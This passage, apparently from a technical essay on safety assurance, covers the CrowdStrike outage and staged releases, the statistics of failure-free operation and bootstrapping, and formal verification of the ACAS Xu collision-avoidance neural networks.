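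CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled surgeries, and some emergency call centres were disrupted. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and expected to lose $380 million in revenue. Stempel reported for Reuters that Delta sued, alleging that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer.

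CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had could no longer start properly. Falcon loads early, before malware has a chance to run, so the file could crash a machine before a corrected one arrived. According to GeekWire, the original remedy was to start each machine in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and delete the file. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) described hospitals restoring systems by hand and using backup procedures to keep treating patients. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on July 22, and about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were online again by July 29, ten days after the outage began.

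CrowdStrike now treats detection rules as code and releases them to successive groups of machines, starting with its own. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) also describes software that recognises repeated crashes and automatically switches the computer to safe mode. Customers can delay updates or lock a machine to one version, but heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* points out that this also delays their protection against the newest attacks.

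CrowdStrike could have learned much of this from its competitor Symantec, which crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates incrementally and built an automatic way to restore a working system. Representative Eric Swalwell asked at the hearing whether CrowdStrike had considered that incident. Unlike airlines, which must act on a regulator's directive, security companies were free to ignore Symantec's experience.

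### Conditions for learning from release

A developer can safely learn from a release if the first group to receive it is small, faults show quickly, the people affected can bear the harm, and rollback works.

Which machines are in the first group matters as well as how many. The estimate *p* × *n* × *T* treats harms as separate, so a hundred crashed computers count as a hundred times as bad as one. But a hospital can work around one dead computer, while losing all of them may force it to postpone surgery. Releasing CrowdStrike's file to 1 percent of the affected machines would have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million, which is far better unless those 85,000 are concentrated in a few hospitals. Random selection, as in Google's staged rollouts, would avoid that concentration but still include some critical machines. CrowdStrike's customers can now update test machines first and critical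 ones last.

A staged release also catches a fault only if the fault shows up in something the developer is monitoring before the release widens. CrowdStrike noticed its fault and withdrew the file within 78 minutes, so limiting the file to a small group of machines for the first two hours would probably have been enough, though it would have delayed protection against new attacks for the rest. OpenAI did release to a small group first, but bad advice may take weeks to cause harm, and the harm may happen where OpenAI cannot see it. When faults are slow to appear, a developer has to wait longer at each stage or act on earlier signs, such as the testers' unease.

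Unless something milder gives warning first, someone has to suffer the harm before the developer can learn from it. That may be acceptable when the harm is a lost message and the user volunteered for early updates, but it is much harder to defend when the harm falls on a patient who has never heard of the software.

For rollback to work, the developer must be able to reach the faulty system without relying on the part that has failed. OpenAI could replace GPT‑4o on its servers without asking users to do anything, while CrowdStrike had to repair computers that would not start. Rollback also requires a safe earlier version. The FAA had no earlier approved version of MCAS to restore on the MAX, so it grounded the aircraft. Replacing an airliner's flight-control software in mid-flight would also be unsafe.

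## How much failure-free operation proves

A developer who releases a system in steps takes each step only if the previous one went well. Aircraft makers also rely on operation without failures, both in test flights and in earlier years of service. In both cases, someone has to decide how much safety this demonstrates. It is usually less than people expect, and simple arithmetic shows why.

### Zero failures in *n* trials

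Suppose a system has an unknown probability *p* of failing each time someone uses it, and that one use does not affect the next. The chance that it gets through *n* uses without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean run is unlikely, so a clean run counts against large values of *p*. Statisticians commonly rule out any value that would have given the clean run less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

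(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If an AI system treats 500 patients without a serious error, its developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 3/500, or 0.6 percent. The true rate may be far lower. But the 500 cases do not rule out a rate close to 0.6 percent, which would mean nearly 6,000 serious errors in a million patients.

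*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that "95 percent confidence" means a run with this few failures would happen at most 5 percent of the time if the true failure rate were above the bound. This is easily mistaken for a 95 percent chance that the system meets the bound. To claim such a chance, an assessor has to take the Bayesian approach of starting with a judgement about which failure rates are plausible and then updating it on the evidence.

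Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did this for an assessor who starts out knowing nothing. Suppose failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ per hour, so that the chance of surviving *t* hours is e^(−λt), and that the assessor gives every value of λ equal weight. After *n* clean hours, each value keeps only a fraction e^(−λn) of its weight. Averaging over what remains, the chance of another *t* clean hours is

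∫ e^(−λ(n+t)) dλ ÷ ∫ e^(−λn) dλ = n/(n + t).

After *n* failure-free hours, and with no other knowledge, the chance of another *n* hours without failure is one half, and the chance of another 10*n* is one in eleven. Other ways of representing ignorance give slightly different odds, but as Littlewood and Strigini point out, these differences cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

### Airliners and cars

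For airliners the gap is enormous. The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours comes from the rule that nobody should expect such a failure in the whole life of an aircraft type. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the aircraft of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. A limit this strict is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system that just meets it would still have about a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

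By the even-odds rule, engineers would have to test a system for a billion hours, or about 115,000 years, without a failure to have an even chance of another billion hours without one. Running 1,000 copies day and night would still take more than a century. To be 95 percent confident that the system met the failure-rate limit, they would need to test for three times as long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli also argued that testing could not establish failure rates this low.

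Realistic testing can probably show, at best, that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours, according to estimates that Bishop (2013) cites in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* He calculates that if each avionics system failed catastrophically once in 10,000 hours, then with 100 critical systems on each aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, there would be about 500,000 fatal accidents annually. The actual number of airliner accidents was around 40, from all causes. Avionics is therefore much safer than testing could have shown. Western aviation regulators accept evidence that the developers followed demanding practices such as those in DO-178C. They do not ask for a statistical demonstration that software is free enough of design faults, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) note in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety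 based on past safe operation*.

Cars have a less extreme target, but much of a self-driving car's behaviour is learned, so its makers have less analysis to rely on. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no worse than that average. This figure follows from the 3/*n* bound, using a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take more than 12 years to drive that far.

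That would only show that the cars were as safe as average drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said it would be "a disaster" if driverless cars killed even 320 people a year in Germany, a tenth of the current toll. They infer that the public may expect cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing a hundredfold improvement would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. A large robotaxi fleet such as Waymo's can drive hundreds of millions of miles, but the public is exposed to the risk while the fleet gathers the evidence.

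Developers can reduce the mileage they need by counting events more frequent than deaths, such as near misses or a human driver having to take over. They then have to show how these events relate to deaths, which Bishop and colleagues call a major concern.

Levy and Perl propose certifying neural networks with a method that seems to avoid the 3/*n* bound. Testers make small random changes to a known input and record the network's highest score for a wrong answer each time. They fit a bell curve to these scores and use it to estimate the chance of errors too rare to have appeared in the sample. The method needs fewer tests because it assumes that the curve still holds where there are no data, but Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow one. The method also covers only variations on inputs that the testers already have.

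### Recognising a failure

The arithmetic depends on somebody being able to tell when the system has failed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. If the log records only that a failure occurred, an assessor cannot tell which kind it was. Salako and Muhammad find that even assessors who try to use such data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

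Successes can be just as unclear. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, so part of the operating evidence depends on how accurate the simulation is.

After its first failure, a monitor may also need many further successes to restore the assessor's earlier confidence. Salako and Muhammad calculate that this number approaches 9,999 if the target is 99.99 percent accuracy and the failure ends a very long run of successes.

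### Adding prior confidence

The even-odds rule applies to someone with no other knowledge, but engineers who have analysed a design know more than that. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use what they know. A full Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. In the conservative version, assessors state only what they can defend, such as "we are 95 percent confident that this design has no dangerous faults". They then search all the probability distributions that fit this statement for the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes.

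Suppose 1,000 designs have all passed the same analysis, which gives 95 percent confidence that a design has no dangerous faults. If that confidence is right, 950 of them have none and 50 have at least one. Engineers test each design for 10,000 hours and want to predict how it will perform over the next 100,000.

- If the faulty designs fail about once in 1,000 hours, practically all of them fail during the test, and the engineers reject them.
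- If they fail about once in 10 million hours, nearly all 50 pass, but on average fewer than one fails in the next 100,000 hours.
- The worst case is in between, at about one failure in 41,000 hours. Then about 39 faulty designs pass, and 36 of them fail in the next 100,000 hours.

In the worst case, 36 of the 989 designs that passed later fail, so a design that passes has at least a 96 percent chance of 100,000 clean hours. Without the prior confidence, the chance would be one in eleven. This is the tenfold gain Bloomfield and Rushby describe, in which 95 percent prior confidence and *n* clean hours make another 10*n* likely.

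However, most of that 96 percent comes from the analysis. Someone who is 95 percent sure that a design has no dangerous faults should already be at least 95 percent sure that it will run for any length of time without a dangerous failure. The test only raises this to 96 percent. The tenfold gain also depends on accepting about a 4 percent chance of failure. For an assessor who wants 99 percent confidence, figures from Bishop and colleagues imply that the same test supports less than another 10,000 hours of operation.

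Much depends on whether the 95 percent is justified. Support for it can come from the track record of the development method. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its uses, and the assessor had no opinion of it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eighteen straight successes give 95 percent, provided that the next design resembles the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure that resemblance for software.

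Even careful developers have been badly wrong when assessing systems before operation. Bishop and colleagues mention early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy its rocket. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) add the 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant.

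Even a modest doubt about whether a system is safe can account for most of its estimated risk. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, while the other 10 percent have one in every 100 flights. A passenger on a new model faces an accident risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the possibility that the model is one of the unsafe ones. An unsafe model would almost certainly have had an accident within 1,000 flights, so if there has been none, the risk falls to less than one in 5 million. But if the unsafe models have one accident in every 1,000 flights instead, the risk after 1,000 accident-free flights is still about one in 25,000.

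Prior confidence is harder to establish for learned systems. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have substantial confidence that a self-driving car for ordinary roads has no dangerous faults. They see better prospects for vehicles in mines, factories and other controlled places, where a simple runtime guard might be reliable enough for the safety argument to rest mostly on it. For ordinary cars, an assessor could make the weaker claim that the failure rate is very probably below some small limit. In one of their examples, this reduces Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 69 million, but the assessor must already be 90 percent confident that the car is 100 times safer than the target. Justifying that confidence before driving those miles would be most of the work of showing that the car is safe.

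### Bootstrapping

When a new type of aircraft enters service, it is enough to have confidence in its first year of flying rather than in a billion hours. Only a few aircraft will fly that year, perhaps for 100,000 hours in all, and with the tenfold gain, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to support that. If the year passes without a failure, the 110,000 failure-free hours support confidence in another 1.1 million, and five such steps take the total past a billion. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applied the same reasoning to six-month periods, and contrasted the 62 million flights that the A320 series had made by then with the thousand or so that a new type might make before certification.

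Bishop and colleagues worked out how quickly a fleet can grow on this basis. If a factory delivers vehicles at a steady rate, the total hours of operation increase with the square of time: after twice as long, the fleet has run for four times as many hours. If past operation supports *k* times as much again, *t* years of experience therefore support another

(√(k + 1) − 1) × t years.

The table below gives some of their results for an assessor who wants a 95 percent chance of no accident.

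| Prior confidence that the design has no dangerous faults | Further operation supported, as a multiple of past operation | Further years supported per year of steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 3 | 1 |
| 93% | 10 | 2.3 |

Faster growth shortens the period for which a manufacturer can be confident. In one example, a manufacturer with *k* = 5 quadruples production after five years, and that period drops from 7.2 years to 4.5. The period takes another three years to recover.

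Staged software releases often grow much faster than the low rows of the table allow. A developer who moves from 1 percent of users to 10 percent for the same length of time multiplies exposure by ten, and needs 93 percent prior confidence to have a 95 percent chance of no harm.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping from tests and accumulated experience alone. The even-odds rule supports his objection. If all we know about a system is that it has run for 10,000 hours without a failure, its chance of reaching a billion hours without one is only one in 100,000. Each failure-free period makes the next look safer, but the next also covers more hours. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it starts from justified prior confidence, as theirs does.

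Koopman also objects that early users bear more risk, and Bloomfield and Rushby agree. In the airliner example, the calculation allows about a 4 percent chance of failure in the first 100,000 hours and about the same in the next 1.1 million. The first passengers therefore face roughly ten times the hourly risk of those who fly in the later period, and several hundred times the limit of one failure in a billion hours. These are worst-case figures, and the true risk may be much lower. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the arrangement is ethical because the risk is tolerable even at the start, and experience then lowers the estimate further. They appeal to the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable".

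Their reply works if somebody sets a tolerable level of risk for the first period as well as for the fleet's lifetime. A 4 percent chance of losing an airliner in its first year would be hard to call tolerable, so an airliner would need stronger prior confidence than their illustration assumes. They also don't say whether the early passengers should know that they are among the first.

### Finding and repairing faults

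Bootstrapping assumes that nothing fails. Bishop's 2013 model deals with what happens when something does, and the developer tries to fix it. Suppose the software has *N* dangerous faults, and that after each failure there is a probability *p*(fix) that engineers correctly diagnose and repair the fault behind it. A fault then causes 1/*p*(fix) failures on average before it is gone. If each failure has a probability *p*(accident) of leading to an accident, the expected numbers over the whole life of the fleet are at most

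failures = N ÷ p(fix)

accidents = N × p(accident) ÷ p(fix).

Neither formula contains the failure rate. If the fleet stops flying during each repair, a fault that appears often and one that appears rarely eventually cause the same number of failures. The formulas also cover mistakes in the requirements, as long as *N* includes them.

Bishop's example is an avionics unit with one dangerous fault, a 10 percent chance of repair after each failure, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a failure causes an accident. He expects 10 failures and 0.01 accidents, rising to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents if the fleet keeps flying and each repair takes three months. If the manufacturer sells 10 units a month for five years, the accident rate is about 1.3 per billion hours, compared with 100 per billion without repairs. Bishop accepts that the first users may face a higher risk. He says regulators do not currently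 accept this kind of argument, and suggests using it to support a claim that the critical code has no faults.

The result depends heavily on *p*(accident). Of the three airline flights on which a false sensor reading is known to have set off MCAS, two crashed. If *p*(accident) were two in three, a single fault would cause an expected 0.67 accidents even if it were repaired perfectly after the first failure. Repairing faults after they cause failures works for airliners because other systems and the crew usually prevent a failure from becoming a crash, and engineers have to put that protection in place before anyone flies.

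Repairs also bring diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose engineers fixed faults as they appeared during testing. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time increased almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the rest take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

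Bishop assumes that repairs never introduce new faults, or at least none worse than an incomplete repair. Littlewood and Strigini consider this unsafe for critical software, because there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. The assumption is even weaker for learned systems, because retraining a network to correct one mistake may disturb behaviour that was fine before. Bishop and colleagues warn that the failure rate could fluctuate instead of steadily falling.

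### What an update does to earlier evidence

Every repair produces a new version, but the failure-free record comes from the old one. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars has driven 300 million miles without a death, which supports an upper limit of one death per 100 million miles. The company then installs new software. If the old miles no longer count, the upper limit after a million new miles without a death is three deaths per million miles, or 300 times higher. If the fleet drives 10 million miles a month and the company updates the software monthly, the limit would never fall below three deaths per 10 million miles, about 30 times the rate for human drivers.

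If an update leaves most of the software unchanged, some of the old evidence should still count. Counting all of it is risky, because even a small chance of a serious new fault matters. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the update has introduced a fault that kills someone every 100,000 miles, the expected rate rises by one death per 100 million miles, which is as large as the limit the company had established by driving 300 million miles.

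A staged release can detect that fault. After 300,000 failure-free miles, a fault that severe would have had only a 5 percent chance of staying hidden. A fault that kills someone every 10 million miles would take 30 million failure-free miles to exclude with the same confidence. If there is a 10 percent chance that the update introduced this second fault, it adds as much expected risk as the first, but a small test group is very unlikely to find it.

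To carry the old evidence over, the company needs a convincing argument that the new version is no worse than the old one. Bishop and colleagues point out that it could then treat the old miles as if the new version had driven them, and any error would understate the new version's safety. However, nobody can be certain that the new version is no worse.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old evidence is worth when that belief is uncertain. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven through winter and will now drive through summer in the same city. The paper divides driving into scenarios, short sequences of events on the road. An assessor is 80 percent confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and wants to claim that it fails in at most one in 1,000 in summer.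 Difficult conditions make up 14 percent of winter scenarios and 9 percent of summer ones, so the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no worse.

With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, the assessor can be at least 84.4 percent confident in the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9 percent, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. More winter driving after that adds very little, because it cannot show whether summer is no worse than winter.

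Only the season changes in this example, not the software. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, and updates are probably harder to handle. Weather records can support the belief that summer is easier, but no such record exists for code that nobody has run. Replacing a weak part of a machine with a stronger one usually improves the whole machine, but Littlewood and Strigini explain that software lacks this continuity. A small change in the code can produce a large change in behaviour.

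Replaying old situations provides useful but limited evidence. If the new version handles 10,000 recorded scenarios without a failure, it could still fail in up to three in 10,000 similar ones under the 3/*n* bound. For rarer failures, engineers need to show from the design that the update cannot affect the parts that prevent accidents. For instance, they might keep the runtime guard separate and unchanged, and show that it still works whatever the updated network does. The guard's failure-free record would then remain useful, though the new network might expose it to situations that were rare before.

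Engineers also have to know what each piece of evidence depends on. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which discusses robots that revise their own learning procedures, proposes recording the component versions each safety check covered and marking the check as out of date when any of those components changes. Some dependencies are easy to miss. For example, a robot's controller may produce numbers on an internal scale that other software converts into movements. If an update changes the scale, a safety limit of 0.5 allows a different movement, even though nobody edited the limit.

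Lee and colleagues suggest a safety case built for systems that keep changing. Developers would compare each new version with the previous one, link test results to specific versions, and set alert thresholds for each version's performance in use. They would also argue separately that the controls on updates and rollback work. Such a case would show which claims an update has called into question, but developers would still have to find new evidence for them.

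## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers have proved that some neural networks have certain properties for every input in a stated range. Many of the early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, which is still the standard example of a learned component that engineers can analyse. ACAS Xu suits this kind of analysis because its networks are small, their inputs are a handful of numbers, and a table gives the right answers.

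### From a table to 45 networks

Regulators require large airliners to carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. ACAS X is its planned successor, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Seven quantities describe an encounter with another aircraft (the intruder): the intruder's distance, bearing and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's last advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A strong turn is 3 degrees a second, twice as fast as a weak one.

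The designers worked out the advice in advance. They divided each quantity into steps and calculated the expected penalty of each advisory for every combination, counting both collisions and unnecessary alerts. In flight, the computer looks up the situation and chooses the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

The resulting tables are very large. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five of them, one for each previous advisory. Each takes up 944 megabytes and covers almost 90 million situations, formed by combining 41 distances, 39 bearings, 39 headings, 12 speeds for each aircraft and 10 times. A current flight management computer has about 512 megabytes of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

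A neural network can approximate a table in much less space. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that replaced the tables with 45 networks, each for one combination of time and previous advisory. Each network has five inputs, 300 hidden units and five outputs, one score for each advisory. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

The networks do not reproduce the tables exactly. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the prototype networks with the tables at every point those networks cover. The networks agreed with the tables 92 to 99 percent of the time where the table entry was "clear of conflict", but only 57 to 70 percent of the time where it was a turn. An overall average can hide the lower agreement on turns. For example, if nine situations in ten need no turn, a network that matches the table in 97 percent of those and 60 percent of the others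 still matches it 93 percent of the time overall.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) nevertheless found in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that networks performed as well as the table in simulated encounters. Both results can be true because many disagreements, such as a weak left turn in place of a strong one, are probably harmless, and the system issues new advice every second. But a few disagreements could turn a drone towards the intruder. A collision cannot be reversed, and a mistake that occurs only in a rare arrangement of aircraft might go unnoticed for years. Designers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this too few to rule out such a mistake.

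### How a solver proves a property

Each hidden unit in these networks multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the unit is on and outputs the total. Otherwise, the unit is off and outputs zero.

Once we know which units are on, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so standard methods can find its highest and lowest possible outputs. But 300 units can be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, a solver can rule out most combinations without examining them.

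A network with two hidden units is small enough to check by hand. Let *x* be the intruder's sideways position in miles, negative to the left and positive to the right. The network computes

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b.

Suppose we want to prove that if the intruder is within a mile on either side, the output *y* is never more than 1.

1. The solver first propagates bounds through the network. Since *x* is between −1 and 1, *a* and *b* are each between 0 and 1, so *y* is between 0 and 2. This does not prove the property, because it allows for *a* and *b* both being 1, which cannot happen.
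2. The solver then splits the problem on the first unit. If that unit is on, *x* is between 0 and 1. Then −*x* is never positive, so the second unit must be off. The output is just *x*, which is at most 1.
3. If the first unit is off, *x* is between −1 and 0. The output is then −*x*, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover every position in the range, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in it. Two units have four on-off combinations, but the solver had to check only two cases because the bounds determined whether the second unit was on or off in each.

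If a property is false, the solver finds an input that violates it. For example, if we claim that *y* is always at least 0.5, the solver can return *x* = 0.2, where *y* is 0.2. Engineers can then run the network on that input to confirm the failure.

### The Reluplex study

Katz and colleagues built a solver, Reluplex, that puts off splitting. It starts with trial values that may break the on-off rule for some units, then repairs those units one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. They found that splitting on about 10 percent of the units was often enough for the bounds to settle the rest.

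"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" reports using the solver to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One property is that if the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit (lower scores are better). The solver proved this for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. The proofs took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits. That is about 37,000 splits per network, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off combinations of each network's 300 ReLU units.

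Another property requires that, in similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory. This property failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which the researchers reported a result. They considered this acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

Boniol and colleagues later checked the same ten properties on the original tables. The results for five of them show how a conclusion proved for a network can be false for the table.

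| Property | Katz and colleagues, on the networks | Boniol and colleagues, on the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Proved for 42 networks | Hold |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for the one network checked | Fails if the previous advisory was a right turn |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Ran out of time on the one network checked | Fails if the previous advisory was a weak turn |
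| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Fails on the one network checked | Holds |

The last row records an error that compression introduced. The solver found an input for which the network gives a wrong answer and the original table a correct one. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

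In the second and third rows, the table itself violates the property. The error may be in the table or in the property. For example, a drone that is already turning right may not need to turn harder. A solver cannot determine which is wrong, because it checks whether a network satisfies the property, not whether the property is correct.

### What verification tools can handle now

Researchers in neural network verification have held an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that each tool had 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu checks. Some of these checks originally took days, and others never finished.

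The best tools still propagate bounds and split cases, but they use graphics processors to handle many cases at once, and their bounds are tighter. In the small network above, *a* is zero when *x* = −1 and one when *x* = 1, and in between it never rises above the straight line joining those two points, which is (1 + x)/2. Similarly, *b* never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so *y* is at most 1, and the tool proves the property without splitting. The simpler bounds gave 2 because they did not account for *a* and *b* depending on the same *x*.

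*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 the competition's networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. The largest network classifies photographs, and the competition set only 18 checks on it. A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, because a narrow question about a huge network can be easier to answer than a broad question about a small one.

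The tools also make mistakes. In 2025, under the stricter of two scoring rules, three of the seven tools, including the one that came second, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers now include problems with hidden counterexamples, so any tool that reports a proof for one of them must have a bug.

Rounding causes a subtler problem, because solvers often reason as if arithmetic were exact, while computers round the result of each calculation. In 2025 the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another. They now run every proposed counterexample in a fixed software environment, but Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on the details of the arithmetic. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic therefore may not hold for the same network on an aircraft's computer. Katz and colleagues had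 also warned that, because of rounding, Reluplex could not fully guarantee its results.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write vibecheck, the second-placed tool in 2026, over two months. If capable tools can be written this quickly, engineers need a way to check their answers without having to trust the tools. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. For claims that no counterexample exists, Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

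### Safety nets

Instead of proving selected properties, engineers can find every place where a network disagrees with the table and store the right answer there. Christensen and colleagues call this a safety net, and it takes four steps:

1. Train the network on the whole table.
2. Run it on every situation in the table and compare the advisories.
3. Save each situation that the network gets wrong, with the correct advisory, in a small fallback table.
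4. In flight, check the fallback table first, and use the network only if the situation is not there.

Developers normally hold back some data to test whether a network can handle new cases. Here they don't, because the table already contains every case the network will meet, and the aim is to memorise the table. A poor network makes the fallback table bigger but doesn't make the combined system less accurate.

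Christensen and colleagues tried this in August 2026 on two simplified open-source systems, one for horizontal turns and one for climbs and descents.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations in the table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks agree with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Situations in the fallback table | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
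| Size of fallback table | 1.5 MB | 221 MB |

Both systems match their tables in every listed situation, respond in well under a millisecond, and would fit on current flight computers.

The guarantee covers only the listed situations. Real positions fall between them, so the safety net rounds each one to the nearest listed position. If the 41 bearings in the horizontal table are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift an intruder 20,000 feet away by almost 1,600 feet to one side. According to Christensen and colleagues, the original system instead interpolates between neighbouring entries. An earlier safety net, from 2021, also covered positions between the listed ones, but only for one speed for each aircraft and one value of the time to lost vertical separation. Its developers divided the space into 304,000 boxes and used solvers to check that the network matched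 the table throughout each box.

The simplified systems are also much smaller than the real one. For example, the horizontal system fixes both aircraft's speed at 200 feet a second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion situations, compared with 54,000 here. They present their results as a demonstration of the method.

The safety nets save less memory than Christensen and colleagues' comparison suggests, because it uses the far larger ACAS Xu tables, which need 4 gigabytes. The two simplified systems need only the chosen advisory for each situation, without the scores. At one byte per situation, a plain list would take about 2 megabytes for the horizontal system and 35 for the vertical one, which is less than the safety net takes in each case. Christensen and colleagues expect that better encoding would shrink the vertical safety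 net to about 20 megabytes.

Boniol and colleagues store each of the five large tables as a decision diagram instead of a neural network. A diagram reaches an advisory through a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation, and merges branches that lead to the same answers. The diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes each, compared with 944 for a table, and give exactly the same advisories. On one small computer board, a diagram took 7 microseconds on average to give its answer, and a network took 514. Engineers can also check properties of the diagrams without the special methods that networks require. However, the diagrams leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs when there is more than one intruder.

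If the diagrams can be extended to several intruders, engineers will have little reason to use a neural network for this job. A safety net is possible because somebody has already calculated the right answer for every situation in the table. The network saves memory, but engineers could solve the problem without it. Most developers turn to machine learning because they have no table of right answers.

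### No table for a pedestrian

To use a solver, an engineer has to state a property in terms of the network's inputs. This is simple for ACAS Xu, where the engineer can specify that the other aircraft is within a set distance and that its bearing is close to a given angle. For a camera, the engineer would have to define a pedestrian or a stop sign in terms of pixels, which nobody can do.

Each of the competition's image problems instead uses a particular picture with a known label, and the task is to determine whether small changes to the picture can alter the network's answer. For each of three networks that recognise road signs, the problems cover three photographs and five sizes of change to the pixels. Another set concerns an indoor robot whose camera moves slightly, by about a hundredth of a millimetre in one example. A successful proof for a photograph of a stop sign shows that the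 network will still recognise the sign in that photograph after any change of the given size, but the proof does not cover a different stop sign or the same one in snow.

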